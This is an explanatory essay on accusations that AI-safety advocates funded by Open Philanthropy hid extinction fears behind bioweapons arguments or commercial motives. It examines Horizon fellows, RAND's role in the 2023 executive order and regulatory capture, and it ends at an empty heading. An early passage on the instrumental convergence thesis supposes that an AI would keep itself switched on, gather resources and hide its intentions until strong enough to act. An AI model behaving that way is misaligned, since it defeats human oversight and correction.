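# When moderate arguments for AI safety are read as a hidden agenda

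## The groups, the arguments and the accusation

Some people want governments to regulate advanced AI because they fear it could wipe out humanity. They often argue for regulation on other grounds, such as bioweapons, hacking or national security, and critics have accused them of hiding their real reason. In September 2023 Jeff Alstott, a scientist at the think tank RAND, testified to a Senate panel about AI's dangers, especially bioweapons. Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". The next month, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) described Alstott as a well-known effective altruist, part of a movement much concerned with human extinction. It also reported that RAND had received more than $15 million that spring from the movement's largest funder.

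The real case is more complicated than the accusation suggests. Politico itself reported that Alstott's testimony dealt with existential risk, so Romney could learn of that fear from the testimony, and a RAND spokesperson said that its rules prevent funders from influencing its findings. For a simpler case, suppose that an adviser who thinks AI will probably kill everyone talks to a legislator for half an hour, only about bioweapons. Some months later, the legislator reads in the newspaper what she believes and whose grant paid her salary, and has to decide how to interpret what she told him.

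The adviser used *moderated framing* when she argued for AI safety measures on more immediate or familiar grounds than her greatest fear. *Candor* would have meant stating that fear, and how strongly she held it, from the start. The newspaper article was an *exposure* because the legislator learned of her belief and her funder from someone else. If she had told him herself, it would have been *disclosure*. If he concludes that her stated reason concealed the real one, he is making the *hidden-agenda charge*.

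### The fear of extinction

An existential risk, in this case from advanced AI, is one that could wipe out humanity or permanently take away its control over its future. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2024) sets out the basic argument that people could build a machine far better than any human at the kinds of thinking needed to take over the world, and that this could happen fairly soon. Unless the builders align the machine's goals closely with human values, it may develop quite different goals and put them ahead of human welfare.

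Two ideas support the last step. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any final goal can go with any level of intelligence, so a machine will not become kind just by becoming clever. The instrumental convergence thesis is that some intermediate goals are useful whatever the final goal is: staying switched on, acquiring resources, and concealing one's intentions until one is strong enough to act on them. Häggström grants that nobody has proved these ideas as one proves a theorem, but thinks the support is good enough that ignoring them would be foolish.

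People who work on this problem call their field AI safety. Häggström distinguishes it from AI ethics and AI accelerationism. AI ethics researchers mostly study harms from present systems, such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. Accelerationists think the greatest danger is that excessive caution will slow progress. Both camps have made the hidden-agenda charge, although they want opposite things from regulators.

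Bioweapons are part of the extinction argument. Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley* (2023) described the most ardent believers as fearing that an AI smarter than its makers could destroy humanity of its own accord, or that terrorists could use it to make a deadly pathogen. So someone who fears extinction has her own reason to worry about bioweapons. Whether the worry is sound depends on *uplift*, how much an AI system improves a person's ability to do something harmful compared with the tools they already had. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, objected that the supposedly dangerous information in one bioweapons study was "stuff that you can literally Google", meaning that the uplift was close to zero.

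### Effective altruism and Open Philanthropy

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) traces it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to the most effective charities. Mosquito nets, which prevent malaria deaths very cheaply, were an early favorite. Many members later went to work at leading AI companies, often on safety, because they thought advanced AI had a good chance of destroying humanity unless someone found a way to keep it obedient to human instructions and values. The movement's "longtermists" were especially interested in AI. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) explains that they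 give top priority to protecting future generations from catastrophe.

Effective altruism has no leader or official spokesperson. Zachary Robinson heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the movement without directing it. In eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), Robinson said that AI safety now gets more emphasis than any other cause, but global health and development has received much more money for many years.

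Open Philanthropy is the largest funder linked to the movement. It began as a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. According to GiveWell (2017), it became independent in June 2017. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Announcing the change, Coefficient Giving (2025) said it had helped the couple give away over $4 billion and had supported AI safety since 2015, alongside malaria vaccine trials, housing reform and farm animal welfare.

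AI's share of the money has been growing fast. In Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the head of that work put its AI safety commitments at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected them to pass $1 billion in 2026. Biosecurity grants, which it counts separately, rose from $30 million to $65 million and then to more than $150 million in part of 2026. If the AI commitments keep growing at this rate, Robinson's point about where the money goes may not hold much longer.

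### What was already public

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence for people to sign. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent scientists in the field; Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who run OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic; Bill Gates; and Ted Lieu, a sitting congressman. Moskovitz also signed. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) advertised the statement as a warning from top scientists.

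The man whose fortune paid for Open Philanthropy's grants had publicly signed a warning of extinction more than four months before Politico's investigation of its network. The funder, now called Coefficient Giving, also lists "permanent disempowerment or extinction of humanity by misaligned AI" among the risks it wants to reduce in a call for research proposals on AI governance. Robin Hanson, an economist and former effective altruist, told Politico in late 2023 that the movement's people in Washington were "ratcheting up the stakes to the max".

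This makes it hard to accept one popular summary of the affair. Introducing Politico's findings to *Fortune* readers, Lazzaro (2023) wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington". Even if some of that influence was covert, the belief itself was not hidden.

The statement settles less than its defenders might like, though. It gives no probability of extinction, so a person who puts the chance at one in a hundred can sign it, and so can a person who thinks extinction nearly certain. Lieu signed it, and some months later told Politico that he was not sure AI posed a threat of that kind at all. The organizers also wrote in the preamble that people can find it "difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks, and that they hoped to make this easier, which suggests they thought some people had been holding back. Publishing a list is also no substitute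 for telling people directly, since the legislator who heard only about bioweapons had never opened the web page and so learned nothing from it.

### Four things that the accusation runs together

When the legislator complains that the adviser hid her agenda, he may mean any of four things: that she stressed one true concern over another, withheld a stronger belief, failed to disclose a funder, or asserted something she did not believe. These acts differ considerably in how bad they are and in how one would prove them.

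She may only have chosen which of her true concerns to stress. Everybody who argues in public does this, and some say so. Häggström writes that he still thinks the longtermist argument for AI safety is valid but has become less keen on using it in public debate, where he prefers to stress that AI may kill all of us and our loved ones within years. His preferred argument is the more alarming one, so choosing an emphasis need not mean softening anything. Advocates sometimes choose with the help of *message testing*, which uses surveys or experiments to compare how strongly different arguments affect an audience. A leaked message test would look bad, but it would only show that someone picked an argument for its effect, and she might still believe all of it.

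If the adviser had raised bioweapons among friends or worked on them outside AI, when she had nobody to persuade, that would be evidence that she cared about the subject and was only choosing an emphasis. Open Philanthropy's separate biosecurity grants are similar evidence about the organization, but they are not conclusive, because someone who fears extinction might pay for pandemic defenses for that reason.

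A different complaint is that she withheld a stronger belief. She told the legislator that AI carries serious risks, but over dinner she tells her friends that she puts the chance of extinction at one in three. Proving this requires both statements, made by the same person at about the same time, so forecasts, forum posts and private emails matter here in a way that public lists do not. It also matters whether anyone asked, because dodging a direct question about extinction is worse than never getting one. Émile Torres, a philosopher who left the movement and now criticizes it, told Politico of many conversations, at least five years earlier, about how to get officials to take existential risk seriously. Torres, who has no motive to flatter these people, remembers them wanting officials to hear about their greatest fear. The account does not show what they later said in any particular office.

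Failing to disclose a funder is a matter of money, and the question can usually be settled by checking grant records, staff biographies and what the adviser told the office before the meeting. David Skaggs, a former congressman who long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, told Politico that "there should be full disclosure of where these folks are coming from", referring to a fellowship that used Open Philanthropy's money to place staff in Congress. Disclosure can be brief. Justen, in *A guide to the AI tribes*, says at the top that his employer gets money from Coefficient Giving, "a major player in this story".

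An adviser whose grant is on the public record has still not disclosed it to a legislator who has no reason to look it up. Grants may also have become harder to look up. In Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), its communications director recalled that the organization once published notes from nearly every conversation with an expert, and said that this "didn't scale well". Its funds used to share one central grants database, but each now has its own set of featured grants.

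The most serious possibility is that the adviser said something she did not believe. Showing this would require a record from the time of her private disbelief, such as an email calling the bioweapons argument weak but useful. A mistaken or badly supported claim about bioweapons would not be enough. Lieu, who had doubts about the existential threat, said of those in the tech industry who warn of it, "I believe that they believe what they're saying". But someone can sincerely fear extinction and still exaggerate the danger of bioweapons to get people to listen.

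The legislator may also call the bioweapons argument a *pretext*, meaning a stated reason that the adviser's position doesn't depend on, so that she would hold the same position if someone showed it to be false. Pretexts fall under the four acts already described, since a pretext may be a true concern that she stressed or a claim that she did not believe. One test is to wait until the evidence turns against the stated reason and see whether she changes her position. But people often have two reasons for a policy, each sufficient alone. Such a person will keep her position when either one fails, so the test would wrongly class both as pretexts. It also helps to check whether the stated reason shapes what she asks for. An adviser who is serious about bioweapons should want measures such as checks on orders for synthetic DNA, which would do little to restrain a disobedient machine. She should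 also stop using the argument, or at least tone it down, if studies show no uplift.

### Two alleged motives

The accusers disagree about what is being hidden. Some say it is a belief in doom. Wang (2026), in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, alleges that effective altruists made a premeditated effort to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown, through a network of political committees, philanthropies and research groups. Officials in the Trump administration have attacked the movement in similar terms. Others say the hidden motive is commercial gain. They usually allege *regulatory capture*, in which rules are shaped to serve the companies being regulated, typically by burdening smaller rivals. Raji told Politico that only a few companies could cope with a licensing regime for advanced AI, and the most likely winners included OpenAI and Anthropic,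 both of which had financial and personal links to Moskovitz and Open Philanthropy. A spokesperson for Open Philanthropy called the idea that money motivated the group or its funders "misguided".

These are different accusations, and they are in tension. In the doom version, the adviser is sincere about extinction but insincere, or at least selective, about bioweapons. In the strongest commercial version, she need not believe in either risk, because both are ways of promoting a rule that her backers want. Evidence that she really fears extinction supports the doom version and counts against the strongest commercial one. Evidence for the commercial version would come from cases where safety and profit conflict and she chooses profit.

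Hanson observed that many effective altruists think an industry with fewer, more closely watched companies is safer, so they are not eager to break up its concentration. Someone who thinks this could support a rule that enriches the largest firms without caring about anybody's profits. Commercial ties also don't necessarily lead to warnings about AI. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that the movement has grown too close to AI companies to take the lead against them, which is nearly the opposite of the complaint that it invents dangers on their behalf.

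### The cost in trust

The main question is whether the adviser would lose more trust if her moderated framing were exposed than she would have lost by being candid. Candor would have lost her some trust immediately, because some legislators would have dismissed her as soon as she mentioned extinction. Moderated framing loses her none until it is exposed, and then perhaps a great deal. Let *p* be the chance of exposure, *E* the trust she loses if it happens, and *C* the trust she would have lost through candor. Moderated framing has the greater expected loss of trust when *p* × *E* is greater than *C*. Since *p* cannot be more than 1, this requires *E* to be greater than *C*, and if the chance of exposure is even, *E* has to be more than twice *C*.

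*p* is presumably high for an adviser who has signed a public statement and works on a published grant. *C* changes over time. Forlini cites a September 2026 poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, so admitting to the fear probably does the adviser less harm now than it would have in 2023. *E* is the hardest to estimate, partly because it depends on what the legislator thinks the adviser did. Leaving a larger worry unmentioned should harm her less than making up a smaller one.

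## The charge that funded policy staff carried a hidden existential-risk agenda

Suppose the legislator had looked for a second opinion. The adviser who briefed him was a fellow in his own office, so he called a specialist at RAND and another at Georgetown University. Both were as worried about advanced AI as she was, and he took this for three independent judgments. Later he learned that the same foundation had funded all three. Nobody had lied to him, and all three may have believed what they said. But their agreement was weaker evidence than he had thought, because a foundation that chooses people who share its worries will end up funding people who agree with each other, even if it never tells them what to say.

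This is the most persuasive version of the hidden-agenda charge. Most of the facts behind it come from one article by Brendan Bordelon, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, which Politico published on October 13, 2023.

### The network that Politico described

The Horizon Institute for Public Service trains specialists in AI, biotechnology and similar fields, then pays them to work for a year or two in government offices and think tanks. In late 2023, its fellows worked for senators who were writing AI law. Three of these senators, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, were the chief lieutenants on AI to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently proposed requiring companies to get a license to build advanced AI, had a fellow who came directly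 from OpenAI. These arrangements were legal because the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets a nonprofit pay the salary of someone working in Congress or a federal agency.

Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for Horizon's first fellows and, according to Politico, effectively created the organization. It also gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 to study risks from advanced AI and $10 million in May for biosecurity, and let RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, decide how to spend both grants. Matheny was earlier the founding director of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which got almost all its money from Open Philanthropy. CSET received $55 million ahead of its launch in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021. These funding ties make the legislator's two telephone calls plausible.

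RAND and CSET both answered that donors have no say in their findings. That may be true, and Bordelon himself told Schreckinger (2023) in *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* that the grants often come with few conditions beyond the area to study. But a foundation that chooses the subject and funds people who already think it urgent doesn't need to edit their conclusions.

Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, told Politico that the fellowship did not pursue particular policy goals or direct fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship*, the web page for the program that became Horizon's, partly supports his claim about offices. Fellows had to find an office that would take them, though the organizers helped with shortlists, interview coaching and introductions to hiring managers. A fellow who cares about AI will want to work for the senators drafting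 AI bills, and those senators badly need people who understand it, so the pattern among Schumer's lieutenants could have arisen without anyone directing it.

Zwetsloot and a spokesman for Open Philanthropy also pointed out that other bodies, such as TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science, pay for fellows in Congress. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, wanted a stricter rule that would bar fellows from working on issues where their funder has specific policy interests. Applied evenly, this rule would reach well beyond AI. It would presumably affect the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's health policy fellowship, which Open Philanthropy cited as a partial model when it announced its program. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) described an earlier case in AI policy, in which the philanthropic initiative of Eric Schmidt, Google's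 former chief executive, indirectly paid the salary of a White House science official. These precedents show that Horizon's arrangement was ordinary, which is some defense against the suspicion of a plot, but not that legislators should be happy with it.

### The email, the deleted sentence and the ethics expert

Concealment is a separate charge from influence, and Politico's evidence for it was an email, recruitment wording that disappeared, and the opinion of a man who had spent years working on congressional ethics.

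On April 19, 2023, Jeff Alstott of RAND emailed a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI to several members of the Omidyar Network, a network of policy groups that eBay's founder set up. He wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties, that it was "not a RAND report", and that recipients should "keep this document and attribution off the public internet". RAND's spokesman confirmed the email and said Alstott made the request because the document was not yet final.

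People do circulate drafts like this, and Alstott was scrupulous in warning readers that his was not a RAND report. But 40 staffers is a wide circulation for unfinished work, and his request to keep his name off it seems to reflect more than worry about minor errors. Even on an unfriendly reading, though, he was hiding a proposal and its author from the public while showing the proposal to Congress. The email reveals no secret belief, since by October Alstott had testified publicly about existential risk, and Matheny had recommended licensing to a House committee and in the *Washington Post*.

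The recruitment wording is better evidence. In a document last updated in August 2022, Open Philanthropy invited applications from people who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks" and the long-term effects of technology. It added that the program valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. By October 2023, Horizon's fellowship page no longer included the language about shared interests, and spokespeople for both organizations said neither screened candidates for their beliefs about long-term AI risk.

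For the first fellows, at least, that denial is hard to reconcile with how the program was advertised. When Open Philanthropy announced the fellowship on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2021, it said it would look for "sufficient alignment with Open Phil's longtermist interests and priorities". On the application form, it asked candidates how their plans aligned with its goals. When a reader asked how the program differed from TechCongress and the science association's fellowships, Open Philanthropy replied that it was "particularly excited" about fellows who shared its concern with the long-run effects of a few technologies, chiefly AI and biotechnology. In 2023 the spokesmen cited those same two programs to show that Horizon was normal, although the funder had earlier used this shared concern to distinguish Horizon from them.

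A year later, Open Philanthropy (2022) had dropped the word "longtermist" and changed the criterion to alignment with its "priorities in AI, biosecurity, and other global risks". This looks like a small case of moderated framing, since the program was much the same and the new label would puzzle or alarm fewer people. But it was probably not an attempt at secrecy, because both versions were published on a public website, where anyone can still compare them.

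The denial also has some support. Preferring applicants who care about a subject is different from requiring them to think that AI will kill everyone, and Horizon may have dropped its parent's criteria once it became independent. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), Zwetsloot said that he had run the project independently from the start, and that Horizon refuses money from donors who seem to want specific policy outcomes. Some later fellows have published essays against the movement's apocalyptic arguments, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, so if Horizon was still selecting for belief, it was not doing so effectively.

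The ethics expert was David Skaggs, who thought that the use of Horizon suggested an attempt to mask the fellows' ties to Open Philanthropy, effective altruism or the leading AI companies. He asked readers to imagine the American Israel Public Affairs Committee, a pro-Israel lobbying group, supplying foreign policy staff to Congress through an ostensibly independent foundation. The comparison is good, because most people would want to know about such an arrangement. But Skaggs was inferring a motive from the structure, and the funder's own records fit poorly with that motive. Open Philanthropy's public page for the 2022 grant gives the sum, $2,869,940, and names all 15 fellows with their hosts, including the one in Heinrich's office. Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)* lists the same grant. Zwetsloot also gave the *Chronicle* a practical reason for the structure,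 which was that he had no nonprofit of his own at first, so Open Philanthropy housed the program until he could set one up.

The funding that followed gives Skaggs's suspicion more support. In October 2023 Open Philanthropy's spokesman would not tell Politico how much it had spent on Horizon fellows since the first grant, saying the number was "in flux", and Zwetsloot did not answer when asked what share of Horizon's funding it supplied. The Washington Examiner later reported that Good Ventures gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. By comparison, Horizon spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent nonprofit. Both men were stressing in 2023 how separate Open Philanthropy and Horizon were, and the $11.8 million figure would have made that harder to believe.

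Nobody established whether the senators knew who was paying their fellows. Spokespeople for Heinrich, Young and the House Science Committee defended their fellows' work or played down their role, and none complained to Politico about being misled. The lawmakers may have known all along, or they may have been reluctant to admit that they hadn't.

### Whether the agenda was loud or hidden

In a subheading, Politico accused the network of pushing policymakers "to put AI apocalypse at the top of the agenda". If that is right, legislators almost certainly heard about the risk. In the same article, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who helped write the Biden White House's blueprint for an AI bill of rights, summed up the network's message to lawmakers as "You should be scared out of your mind", but also complained that "It's all kind of hidden."

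Both can be true if they concern different things. Venkatasubramanian's second complaint was about conflicts of interest, and a network can talk a lot about its fears while disclosing little about its funding. In that case, the adviser is at fault for not disclosing a funder, and the legislator mistakenly treats one voice as three.

Public warnings about extinction are much harder to reconcile with the accusation that these people talked about bioweapons to hide a fear of extinction. Politico gave no example of a fellow who did this. They could have divided the work, with think-tank experts testifying about extinction while fellows discussed only pandemics, but someone would have to show that this happened.

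Some later reporting suggests the opposite. In *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher at Rutgers, said that her superiors at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had repeatedly pressed researchers to focus on "global catastrophic biological risks", explicitly to secure future grants from Open Philanthropy. The center replied that its work on large biological threats began long before its first Open Philanthropy grant, in 2016, and was not directed at existential threats. If Connell is right, the prospect of grants encouraged researchers to make their subject sound more catastrophic, not more moderate.

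The same article quoted an anonymous biosecurity researcher who called the movement's arrival in Washington "an epic infiltration". The researcher asked for anonymity for fear of blowback from funders linked to the movement, and others did so for similar reasons. Bordelon told Schreckinger that the money had a "chilling effect" on policy people who doubted the existential focus. The reporting does show people in Washington hiding their views on AI risk, but its best evidence is of skeptics doing so. Bordelon said that even critics thought most people on the other side were "true believers".

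### RAND and the executive order

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on October 30, 2023. Its fourth section required companies developing powerful general-purpose models to report to the government on the models' training and safety test results. In December Bordelon reported that Alstott and other RAND staff had given the White House substantial written drafts, particularly for that section. Ted Cruz (2024), then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, recounted this in a letter demanding that Matheny explain RAND's part.

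RAND's descriptions of its role varied. According to Cruz, Matheny acknowledged days before the signing that RAND had helped to draft the order, and a spokesperson later described this help as initial recommendations for some provisions. The Washington Examiner quoted Matheny telling an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed" a key executive action due the following week. A RAND spokesperson subsequently told Fox News that Matheny personally had "no role" in crafting the order. Most of these statements are compatible if Matheny's staff did the drafting, but someone who read only the last one would get a poor idea of what RAND had done. Bordelon also obtained a recording of a meeting where some RAND employees raised concerns about its AI work, and some worried that it had become a vehicle for the movement's ideas.

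Cruz observed that the order contained all six recommendations that Alstott, a senior RAND official, had given in testimony at the Senate hearing on September 19. He offered this as proof of influence, and it is fairly good proof. But anyone who followed that hearing could have known, six weeks before the order, what Alstott wanted and that existential risk was among his reasons. The public was less likely to know that he and his colleagues were also supplying draft text.

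Cruz worried more about surveillance and censorship than about a secret fear of extinction. He wrote that the administration saw AI regulation as an opportunity to spy on Americans and restrict their speech, and that RAND had already helped it to censor social media. He also wrongly called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies". Its money came from Moskovitz and Tuna, although Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic and Open Philanthropy had once given OpenAI $30 million. Cruz used Bordelon's facts as evidence for a different hidden motive. Grant records and job histories do little to distinguish such motives, because a network of people sincerely worried about extinction and a network of would-be censors could leave much the same records.

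### The accusation spreads

In 2025 the *Washington Examiner* took up the story with an article on Horizon that drew attention to export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips to China and which many effective altruists support. Horizon's published profiles mentioned one fellow who had supported export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and another who had researched them at the Commerce Department. Senator Jim Banks, who had hosted a fellow, introduced a bill giving American customers priority over foreign ones for top chips. His office did not respond when the *Examiner* asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill.

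Support for export controls is weak evidence of an existential-risk agenda, because national security hawks want them too, for their own reasons. Horizon said that it takes no policy positions and that host organizations decide what fellows work on. The Washington Examiner also counted nine placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, which would be unusual for a partisan operation.

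A second article, the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, was about the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which pays the salaries of reporters at outlets such as *Time*, Bloomberg and NBC News. Open Philanthropy was the center's largest donor. The program grew from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025, and the *Examiner* found that the fellows often wrote about AI's dangers. Tarbell's director replied that fellows and their newsrooms have complete autonomy.

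The list of suspicious stories included ones about chatbots that might encourage self-harm or eating disorders, deepfakes, cheating, bigotry in AI models and the energy that data centers use. In 2023 critics had complained that Open Philanthropy's money was drawing attention away from present harms like these, but two years later a different critic treated coverage of present harms as a sign of the same money's influence. If stories about extinction and stories about eating disorders both count as evidence of the agenda, it is hard to see what a funded journalist could write about AI's dangers that would count against it.

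One of the Tarbell articles covered attempts to use legal means to expose funders. In 2025, during its court fight with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticized it for information about their funding and any links to Musk. The fellow at NBC News reported accusations that OpenAI was using such tactics to silence opponents, including the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. NBC disclosed that the institute helps to fund Tarbell, which pays the reporter, and did so in the article itself, where disclosure is most useful because readers can see it alongside the reporting it might have influenced.

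OpenAI suspected that a rival's money was involved, and in the institute's case the suspicion had some basis, because *DC vs. Silicon Valley* had reported that a foundation financed by Musk was one of its funders. A subpoena can also obtain private messages, which would be far better evidence of a hidden motive than a list of grants. But a critic with nothing to hide may still feel threatened by a demand for those messages.

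The broadest version of the charge came from David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reported that Sacks blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that had spent $1 billion on propaganda. He relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has spent years mapping the groups that warn of existential risk. Her map has hundreds of entries, including university labs, nonprofits and blogs. She traces much of their money to a few donors, with Open Philanthropy by far the largest, and concludes that the movement is "top down" rather than grassroots.

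Weiss-Blatt's map supports a claim about money, but Sacks's argument also depended on a claim about public opinion. For that he cited polling in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. The two countries differ in so many other ways that the gap is almost no evidence of philanthropy's influence. The $1 billion also includes money for studying the risk, not just publicizing it. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people's fears about AI are of cheating, bias and job losses, which are not what the billionaires talk about. The Tarbell stories weaken his point slightly, since some of the billionaires' money reached reporters covering those subjects, but 16 fellows could hardly have turned a country against AI.

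The industry was also spending openly. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) found that AI companies, executives and investors had given over $180 million to political groups ahead of the 2026 midterm elections. Anthropic was among the donors, so the total can't be assigned to one side of the argument. It also isn't comparable to Weiss-Blatt's figure, which covers many years and includes research. But it makes it hard to regard the safety network as the only source of organized money in the debate.

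By 2026 suspicion in the *Washington Examiner* had moved from what the funders believed to what they might earn. In April its *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) used government records to show that Matheny, while at the White House, had brought in Ben Buchanan from CSET to work on AI policy. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed it. The article stressed that CSET's main donor had invested in Anthropic, though it conceded that donors often support people who already agree with them. Buchanan said that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. In September Crozier (2026) named Anthropic in the headline, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*.

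### What Horizon and its funder disclose now

Horizon is still placing fellows. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) invited students to apply by August 30 for 2027 places in federal agencies, Congress and think tanks. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, no longer runs its own fellowship but has kept the old program's web page online. The page lists managing the long-term effects of AI and biotechnology among the funder's top priorities and says that fellows in Congress would help with "drafting legislation". In 2023, Politico quoted that phrase from the funder's website as a cause for concern.

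Horizon's own finances are harder to follow. According to fundsforNGOs, a directory for nonprofits, Horizon says it takes no government or corporate money and relies on foundations and individuals. In 2023 the Chronicle of Philanthropy named two supporters besides Open Philanthropy, the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation. But Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which draws on tax filings, lists larger gifts for 2024 through the National Philanthropic Trust ($7.5 million) and Vanguard Charitable ($3.4 million) than from any other source. Both manage donor-advised funds, where a donor recommends gifts and the manager makes them in its own name. The entry for the $7.5 million gift gives its purpose as "HEALTH".

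These funds are legal and popular, and donors have many reasons for using them. But they make it impossible to tell from the filings whether the $10.9 million came from Moskovitz and Tuna, from people who share their views, or from someone else. In 2022 anyone could look up who was paying for the fellow in Heinrich's office, but a senator who hosts a fellow today and wants to know who is paying would do better to ask Horizon than to search the tax records.

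## The charge that safety warnings serve the companies that make them

Suppose the legislator looks up the foundation that funded his adviser and finds that its main donor has also invested in a company that builds AI. He had suspected the adviser of hiding a fear of extinction, but now he wonders whether the fear is itself a sales technique, because the company may end up with fewer competitors if Congress regulates AI as dangerous.

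This suspicion is based on real ties. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Dustin Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021, that an Open Philanthropy program officer sat on Anthropic's board, and that Open Philanthropy's former chief executive is married to Anthropic's president. Moskovitz pledged to put any returns back into his philanthropy, so the investment shouldn't make him personally richer. But his foundation can give away more if Anthropic is worth more, so the pledge doesn't entirely remove his interest in the company's success.

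### How a costly rule can help a company

The usual explanation for why a company would want a rule that costs it money is that much of the cost of obeying a rule is fixed. A safety audit, for example, costs a small firm about as much as a large one.

Here is an example with invented figures. One company, Large, sells $10 billion of AI services a year, and another, Small, sells $20 million. A new law makes each spend $5 million a year on auditors, lawyers and security staff. That is 0.05% of Large's sales and 25% of Small's. If Small was making a profit of $2 million a year, it now loses $3 million a year, and it closes. Suppose all its customers move to Large, which keeps 30 cents of each extra dollar as profit. Large earns $6 million a year from them, pays $5 million to comply, and is $1 million a year better off than without the law.

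So Large gains only if it makes more profit from the customers it picks up than it spends on complying. If half of Small's customers stopped using AI instead of switching to Large, Large would lose $2 million. But if ten firms like Small closed and all their customers switched, Large would gain $55 million, because it pays for compliance only once.

Requiring a license adds delay and the risk of refusal. A start-up that spends $1 million a month and waits a year for permission has spent $12 million before selling anything, while the established firm goes on selling the model it already has.

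Limits on open models remove a different competitor. The developer of an open model publishes its weights, the numbers that make it work, so anyone can download and run it for little more than the cost of computing. This holds down what Large can charge. A rule can eliminate open models without mentioning them. For example, if developers must be able to withdraw a dangerous model, those who publish weights can't comply, because copies are already on other people's machines.

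### When the burden falls on the largest firms

Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, told Politico in 2023 that rules aimed at the most advanced models would instead give an advantage to start-ups and independent researchers. He said the rules would create "unique hurdles and costs" for companies that already had vast resources, and need not cover start-ups and researchers building less dangerous systems. In the invented example, this is like exempting any firm with sales below $500 million. Large pays its $5 million, Small pays nothing, and no customers switch firms. Even a firm that has just crossed the threshold pays only 1% of its sales.

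Many experts disputed Levine's claim. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown, said that limits on who could work on "risky" AI would give today's leading companies an advantage. His objection exposes a weakness in Levine's argument, because start-ups escape the rules only while their systems are less powerful than the leaders'. A leading company should worry most about a new competitor with enough investors' money to train an equally powerful model, and a rule that applies to powerful models will apply to that competitor before it has earned anything.

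Both men can be right, but about different rules. Duties that apply to every developer favor incumbents, as do licenses that a firm needs before it can start work. Reporting and testing duties that apply only above a high revenue threshold mostly burden incumbents. A threshold based on a model's abilities or training cost spares ordinary start-ups but still burdens well-funded challengers. Someone who fears extinction ought to prefer that kind of threshold anyway, because a model's danger doesn't depend on how much its maker sells.

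In 2023 the argument was mostly about licensing, the form of regulation that best fits the accusation. Sam Altman of OpenAI urged Congress to license developers of advanced AI, and so did RAND's Jason Matheny, who in September joined the trust that helps govern Anthropic. But Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, tweeted in June that he opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners".

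### Critics from the industry and the left

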